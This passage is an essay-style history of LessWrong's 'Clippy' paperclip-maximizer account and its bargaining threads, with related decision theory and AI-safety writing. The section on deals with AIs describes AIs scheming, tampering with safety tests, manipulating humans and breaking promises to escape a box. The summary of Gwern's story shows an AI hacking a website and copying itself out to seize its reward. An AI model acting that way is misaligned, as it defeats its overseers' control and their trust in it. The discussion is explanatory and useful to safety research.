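The user Alicorn offered to promise publicly, in exchange for one bitcoin, not to be more likely to mate with men who had raided Clippy's safe zone. Clippy said its answer would depend partly on how reliable Alicorn's promises were ("I found out that sometimes humans lie") and how much of a threat men currently posed to the zone. It declined for the time being because the threat was low. A bystander worried about discussing strange commitments with a paperclip maximizer at all, but thought mutually beneficial trades were fine.

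In *Help me transition to human society*, Clippy also offered to repay its hosts with household chores done by its robot, which was familiar with "feline biology and psychology" and could look after cats. It once asked to redeem its karma for dollars or, failing that, for a loan. One user who replied to Clippy had bought a small number of paperclips on its behalf.

### Clipmega

Clippy's last thread was a puzzle about paying for something after you already have it. A being called Clipmega knows a better way to make paperclips and will reveal it only if it predicts that doing so will get it a million paperclips. But once people know the method, they can use and share it without paying. The "Alphas", who can set rules for everyone else, therefore plan to make everyone who benefits contribute, which is roughly what a patent does.

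Clippy presented the puzzle as a version of counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for your $100. People who would pay gain an average of ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950 per toss, and people who would refuse gain nothing. But you know the coin landed tails, so paying only costs you $100.

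In another LessWrong thread, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a commenter explains why counterfactual mugging is awkward for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if deciding for every instance of itself that faces the same choice. The version of you that pays and the version that profits are in two worlds that can't both be real, and the problem rules out any promise made beforehand.

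The user JGWeissman objected that Clipmega was closer to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, you see two boxes, one with $1,000 and one with a million, and the million is there only because a predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. Clippy insisted that the two problems were equivalent. JGWeissman disagreed, because timeless decision theory leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in the other. He also noted that an agent that considers only what its actions cause would support the Alphas' plan before Clipmega made its decision and oppose it afterwards.

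JGWeissman seems to have been right. Clipmega's customers have the method in the same world where they pay for it, while the victim of a counterfactual mugging gets nothing in the world where he pays.

Another user suggested paying Clipmega exactly a million paperclips at once and taxing everyone a fraction of a clip. This would be cheaper and more certain, but it would charge people who never used the method, which Clippy's version was meant to avoid. The puzzle was poorly received, with a score of −3 on Clippy's profile page, compared with 49 for the Bitcoin post and 39 for the enforcer post.

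### Deals with AIs today

Researchers now seriously discuss whether humans should make deals with AIs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the usual case, in which an AI has goals its developers didn't intend and is strong enough to try to seize power but not sure of succeeding. If it has no legitimate way to get anything it wants, it may as well try. An offer of money or computing time might give it a reason to cooperate instead.

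The most useful thing the AI could sell is evidence against itself, such as an admission that it had tampered with a safety test or a report that another copy of itself had. Developers can check claims like these, but they can't really check a promise not to take over later. It is also unclear who that promise would bind, since a deal with one chat session may not commit the rest of the model.

Humans can offer money or computing time, but they have a poor record of honesty because developers routinely deceive AIs to test them. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects AIs to be wary of deals for this reason. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that AI companies attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers, never use it falsely, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. An AI that confesses also risks being retrained by its developers. A standing reward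 for evidence of past scheming could encourage an AI to scheme and save the evidence to claim the reward.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tested whether the model Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to them if it had a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. So the experiment supports giving models a way to object, but provides little evidence that offering them money changes what they do.

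Nate Soares of MIRI argues that bargains like these would not work with a superintelligent paperclipper, because it would trade only if trading got it more paperclips. It would have easier ways to get them, such as manipulating the humans involved.

Suppose, though, that the humans can't be manipulated and have the paperclipper locked in a box. They might let it out in return for a promise of half the universe. Soares objects that the paperclipper has a reason to keep this promise only if the humans wouldn't have released an AI that was going to break it. If they look at its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, they will release honest and dishonest AIs alike, and the dishonest ones will get twice as many paperclips.

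Two programs that could read each other's code might do better. A commenter in *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* describes a deal between a friendly AI and a clippy in which each follows the rule "keep my side if I can prove, within a million steps, that we both will". Under this rule, if the statement "we both will keep the deal" is provable, it is true. By a version of Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof and keep the deal. If either follows a different rule, no such proof exists and the deal fails.

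Humans can't offer or check proofs like that. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to know it would keep such a bargain could probably build a friendly one instead, and wouldn't need to bargain. This is a strong argument against letting a superintelligence out because of its promises. It applies much less to paying a weaker AI for evidence that its developers can check before they hand over the money.

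## How did readers judge Clippy, and what has the name come to mean?

Many users who enjoyed bargaining with Clippy also liked the account itself, but some found it a nuisance. It was anonymous, always in character and, early on, sometimes rude.

### The throw-away account

In February 2010, a user complained that Clippy's jokes weren't very original and that "they give someone cover to use a throw-away account to be a dick". The user suspected that a regular commenter was running the account to avoid losing karma under their usual name, and linked to four comments as examples.

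The user Douglas Knight answered that two of the four might be trolling, while the other two were plain insults unrelated to paperclips. He argued that a permanent account gave no more cover for insults than a series of genuine throwaway accounts, since people could vote the insults down either way. Clippy also had a reputation to lose by then, he thought, because readers had ignored it at first and voted down early comments that they would now accept. The two insults had since disappeared, which suggested to him that Clippy regretted them, although a moderator might have deleted them.

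When somebody asked how long an account had to last before it stopped being a throwaway, the critic said it depended on how much karma Clippy built up without losing any by trolling, and that each good comment was only weak evidence. The critic admitted that most of the hostility came from a bad first impression, but still didn't trust Clippy's intentions.

Douglas Knight was right that Clippy had something to lose. But if the author also posted under another name, nothing Clippy said could harm that name's reputation, and this was a large part of the complaint.

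### Can a paperclip maximizer be evil?

In March 2010, one user, apparently Kevin, was still insulting Clippy because the others treated it as harmless. He didn't want it banned, and offered to stop if Clippy gave a good enough answer. This led to an argument about whether a paperclip maximizer can be evil, or whether calling it evil is a category error.

One user argued that an agent is evil if its moral sense is badly miscalibrated, malfunctioning or disabled. Having goals isn't the same as having a morality, the user said, and an agent with no moral sense is neither good nor evil. The user gave the examples of an asteroid that wipes out all life and a deadly virus, which would be bad but not evil, even if evil people had engineered the virus.

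A skeptic asked how a paperclip maximizer differed from a maximizer of power or pain. It was intelligent and had intentions and values, so what was missing? In reply, the first user described two paperclippers that would be evil:

- One has other desires but believes in paperclips as an ideal, struggles to live up to it, and condemns agents who don't share it. It resembles a genocidal dictator who sincerely thinks he is doing good.
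- The other has a basic urge to make paperclips and a higher faculty that should override the urge with more social values, but the faculty has failed. It resembles a sociopath.

The standard paperclip maximizer feels no guilt and judges nobody, and its "values" are only whatever it optimizes. Another user rejected the whole approach, arguing that anything that talks and interacts like a person is a person, that people can be evil, and that "This clippy is an evil person."

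The first user seems right about the machine in the thought experiment, for much the same reason that Aaronson objects to calling it a psychopath. But the theory also implies that a machine built only to maximize pain isn't evil, which counts against it. It also fits the account badly, because the user had never seen it implied that Clippy judged other agents or cared what they thought of it, yet over the years the account sorted people into good and bad humans and took offense at their beliefs about clippys. By the user's own test, that character may have had enough of a morality to be evil, unless its judgments were just a tactic.

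The user who proposed the theory of "clippyness" that month thought Clippy was almost certainly "just a clever person engaged in a whimsical troll", but still replied with several paragraphs of philosophy.

### Karma and affection

In 2011, a reader commenting on Clippy's request for a room and a job was surprised that LessWrong was the kind of community to have a troll. "The thing is, we support his trolling," somebody answered. Someone defending this claim pointed out that Clippy had more than 2,000 karma, but granted that many individual users found the character obnoxious. Another reader, who sided "quite firmly" with those users, objected that people upvote far more often than they downvote, so karma mostly measures how long someone has been on the site.

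The objection is sound. Suppose an account posts 1,000 comments, and each gets three upvotes from fans and one downvote. The account ends up with 2,000 karma even if 50 other readers dislike it but don't vote. Upvotes don't show agreement either. Clippy once asked why a comment had reached 8 points if it hadn't persuaded anyone.

Readers' comments are better evidence of affection. One reader told Clippy, "I love you," because its comments were "brilliant and witty". In Clippy's list of comments and replies, another reader was happy to get an answer from "one of the most well-loved LW celebrities" and promised to take most of the paperclips from the supply room at work so that the employer would have to buy more.

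Some people found the act useful as well as funny. A reader who identified as autistic explained human customs to Clippy at length, partly because it came across as "a rather autistic human", a kind of person the reader liked to help. The reader thought Clippy's questions made everyone spell out things they usually took for granted. In the thread about pronouns, for example, a user had to explain that people mind the wrong pronoun because it can suggest they are bad at their own role and would be better at another, as if someone told Clippy it would be better at making staples. The autistic reader was certain that a human was playing Clippy, and would have been much less friendly to a real paperclipper.

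### Novelty accounts and sock puppets

Around 2013, the user someonewrongonthenet was amused by Clippy but worried that novelty accounts would catch on and drown out serious discussion. Clippy repeated the complaint back almost word for word, but said it was amused by the critic's "account name".

wedrifid made a more serious accusation. He alleged that Clippy had secret sock puppets and had lied about them, and he considered this a violation of good faith. Sock puppets for the sake of humor were one thing, he said, but these were another. He promised to downvote everything Clippy posted and urged all other users to do the same until the account was abandoned. He also expected that Clippy might use several accounts to vote against him, but said he had "karma to spare".

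If the allegation was true, it was worse than rudeness, because someone with several accounts can vote several times. But wedrifid's comment offered no proof that Clippy had lied, and it has a score of −1. Later comments by Clippy scored as high as 17, so few readers seem to have joined the boycott.

### An older nickname

The name "Clippy" for a paperclip maximizer is older than the account. People were using it in September 2008, before LessWrong opened, in an argument about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

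Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) argued that the usual story about two criminals is misleading, because most people care at least a little about the other prisoner. He replaced the other prisoner with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension. The two sides compete for a substance that can cure a human disease or make paperclips:

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
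| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The next day, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* had the two sides play a similar game exactly 100 times. According to classical game theory, both should defect in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they should defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Yudkowsky doubted that rational players would do this.

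Readers who argued about it needed a name for the opponent. Zubon asked how likely "Clippy" was to cooperate in the first round. Another commenter wrote "Clippit", Microsoft's own name for the Office assistant, which makes the source of the joke fairly clear. Both comments seem to date from the original discussion, more than a year before the account appeared. The same thread contains the newest comment on Clippy's profile, which demands that a rival paperclipper prove it.

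Office users had been saying "Clippy" for longer. In *IA and the MS Office Paperclip*, a December 2004 mailing-list discussion, someone reports disabling Clippy immediately on every new computer.

The account probably introduced the lower-case noun "clippy". A few people adopted it, though wedrifid disliked it. In one decision-theory thread, a commenter describes clippies and "staplies" helping each other across parallel universes, each trusting its counterparts to do the same. A list of related topics on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, includes the account and describes it as a "non-FOOMed paperclip maximizer trying to talk to humans". The next entry is a Facebook page called Clippius Maximus, which posts memes about clippys.

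### Gwern's Clippy

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, is about a program that becomes dangerous partly because it has read about Clippy. A researcher leaves an experiment running overnight. The program, HQU, learns to play games, use websites and predict text, and by three in the morning it has a concept of itself as an agent in the world.

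One of the texts is an old web page with a dialogue featuring an evil AI named "Clippy". The company has censored politically sensitive terms in the data, but not "paperclip". To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to work out what Clippy wants. HQU notices that its own training is just what one would expect for such an AI, and assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy.

HQU then imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward and raising the reward enormously. If this is worth more than 100,000 times what HQU could otherwise expect, a one in 100,000 chance that it is Clippy outweighs everything else. HQU starts to favor actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and treats them as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1%. Eventually HQU asks itself "What Would Clippy Do?", breaks into a badly coded website and copies itself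 out. The narrator calls it Clippy from then on.

HQU reasons poorly when it infers from its actions that it is Clippy, because an ordinary program that merely suspected it was Clippy would act the same way. A program trained to imitate characters might still make this mistake.

The story's title and catchphrase come from Microsoft's assistant, and its villain comes from the thought experiment. But HQU, the story's AI, seeks reward rather than paperclips, so "Clippy" is a role it learns from human writing. The LessWrong account was also a role in human writing. However, the story's dialogue is about an AI that behaves well until it can betray everyone, while the account mostly asked for metal and a place to live.

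On LessWrong, readers of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* mostly discussed whether the story was plausible. Yitz found the slow change of name from HQU to Clippy "delightfully chilling". nostalgebraist knew most of the research but couldn't work out a design for HQU that fitted all the details in the story. LGS complained that some of the story's many links didn't support its claims. The user iceman responded with a parody aimed at future language models, assuring them that Clippy was "an amusing fiction" and that they were much more likely to become CelestAI, a fictional AI that satisfies human values through friendship and ponies.

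### Nicer than Clippy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the name Clippy for Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He asks what makes humans better than Clippy, apart from liking better things than paperclips.

Carlsmith begins with utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. Human bodies do this inefficiently, so a sufficiently powerful utilitarian could have a reason to kill everyone and use their atoms for something that produces more pleasure. Preferring happiness to paperclips therefore isn't enough to make an agent safe to live with. Carlsmith thinks the agent also needs to be nice, which means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though not always a decisive one. He doesn't think we should simply adopt everyone else's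 preferences, since some agents are sadists.

Carlsmith then separates two fears about AI. One is that it will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values, rather than ours, will shape the future. To isolate the second fear, he imagines a sect of kind, cooperative, law-abiding humans who like paperclips and fill their backyards with boxes of them. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like collecting stamps.

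Suppose the sect works hard and gradually becomes the most powerful group in the world without breaking any rules. Everyone else is safe and has plenty of room, but most of the universe's resources will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from mass murder. He considers it closer to losing a race for unclaimed land than to being invaded, and he doesn't think it justifies the same violence in response.

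He concludes that if we come to share the world with peaceful AIs whose interests matter morally, we should probably give them some say in its future. In his view, it would be prejudice to exclude them because they aren't human, and if having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many humans too.

The argument depends heavily on Carlsmith's explicit assumption that we somehow know the sect will keep respecting the rules once it is dominant. That is the hardest thing to know about a real AI, since a paperclip maximizer would also be polite while it was weak. His essay is therefore more useful for understanding what we would owe a trustworthy AI than for deciding which AIs to trust.

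The paperclip sect looks a lot like the LessWrong account, which offered to pay rent and do the chores. But Clippy, arguing from "symmetry", offered to help those who helped it. Carlsmith mentions practical benefits like this, but the niceness he has in mind doesn't depend on getting anything back.

### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong's main page on the thought experiment was still titled "Paperclip maximizer" on the LessWrong Wiki in September 2020, but by April 2023 its title was *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Raymond Arnold appears to have made the change, based on the Alignment Forum's list of edits.

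The new name is meant to correct a misreading. Many people thought the story was about a machine whose builders had told it to make paperclips. Researchers call choosing the wrong goal in this way an outer alignment failure. According to a note on the page, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the machine ends up with a goal that its builders didn't choose and that looks arbitrary to them. For instance, they might train it to be helpful and find that its goal is to fill the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips.

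The difference matters because the two failures need different remedies. Careful wording might help prevent a foolish instruction, but it doesn't help when the instruction was fine and the machine learned a different goal.

The first reading is still common. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. The account told the story this way too, claiming that humans built Clippy because they wanted more paperclips. The reading is natural because paperclips are a useful office product, and the revised page still includes a smile-maximizing machine whose builders did choose the wrong goal.

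The revision also changed who was credited with the idea. Older text on the LessWrong Wiki said Bostrom first described the paperclip maximizer in 2003. A later version traced it to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and the current one says Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on a mailing list.

The old wiki's address for "Clippy" now leads to LessWrong's text about squiggles, but the LessWrong Wiki has a separate page called "Paperclip maximizer". That page, last updated in October 2025, defines the goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. This definition would have answered one of Rain's questions to Clippy, since a hundred paperclips that last a century count as 10,000 paperclip-years and one that lasts 100,000 years counts as ten times as many. Clippy, who counted only the number of paperclips, would presumably have preferred the hundred.

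In 2025, people on the forum were still writing posts with titles like "Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation", and in July 2026 a commenter linked to *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both draw on the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, not the Clippy account.
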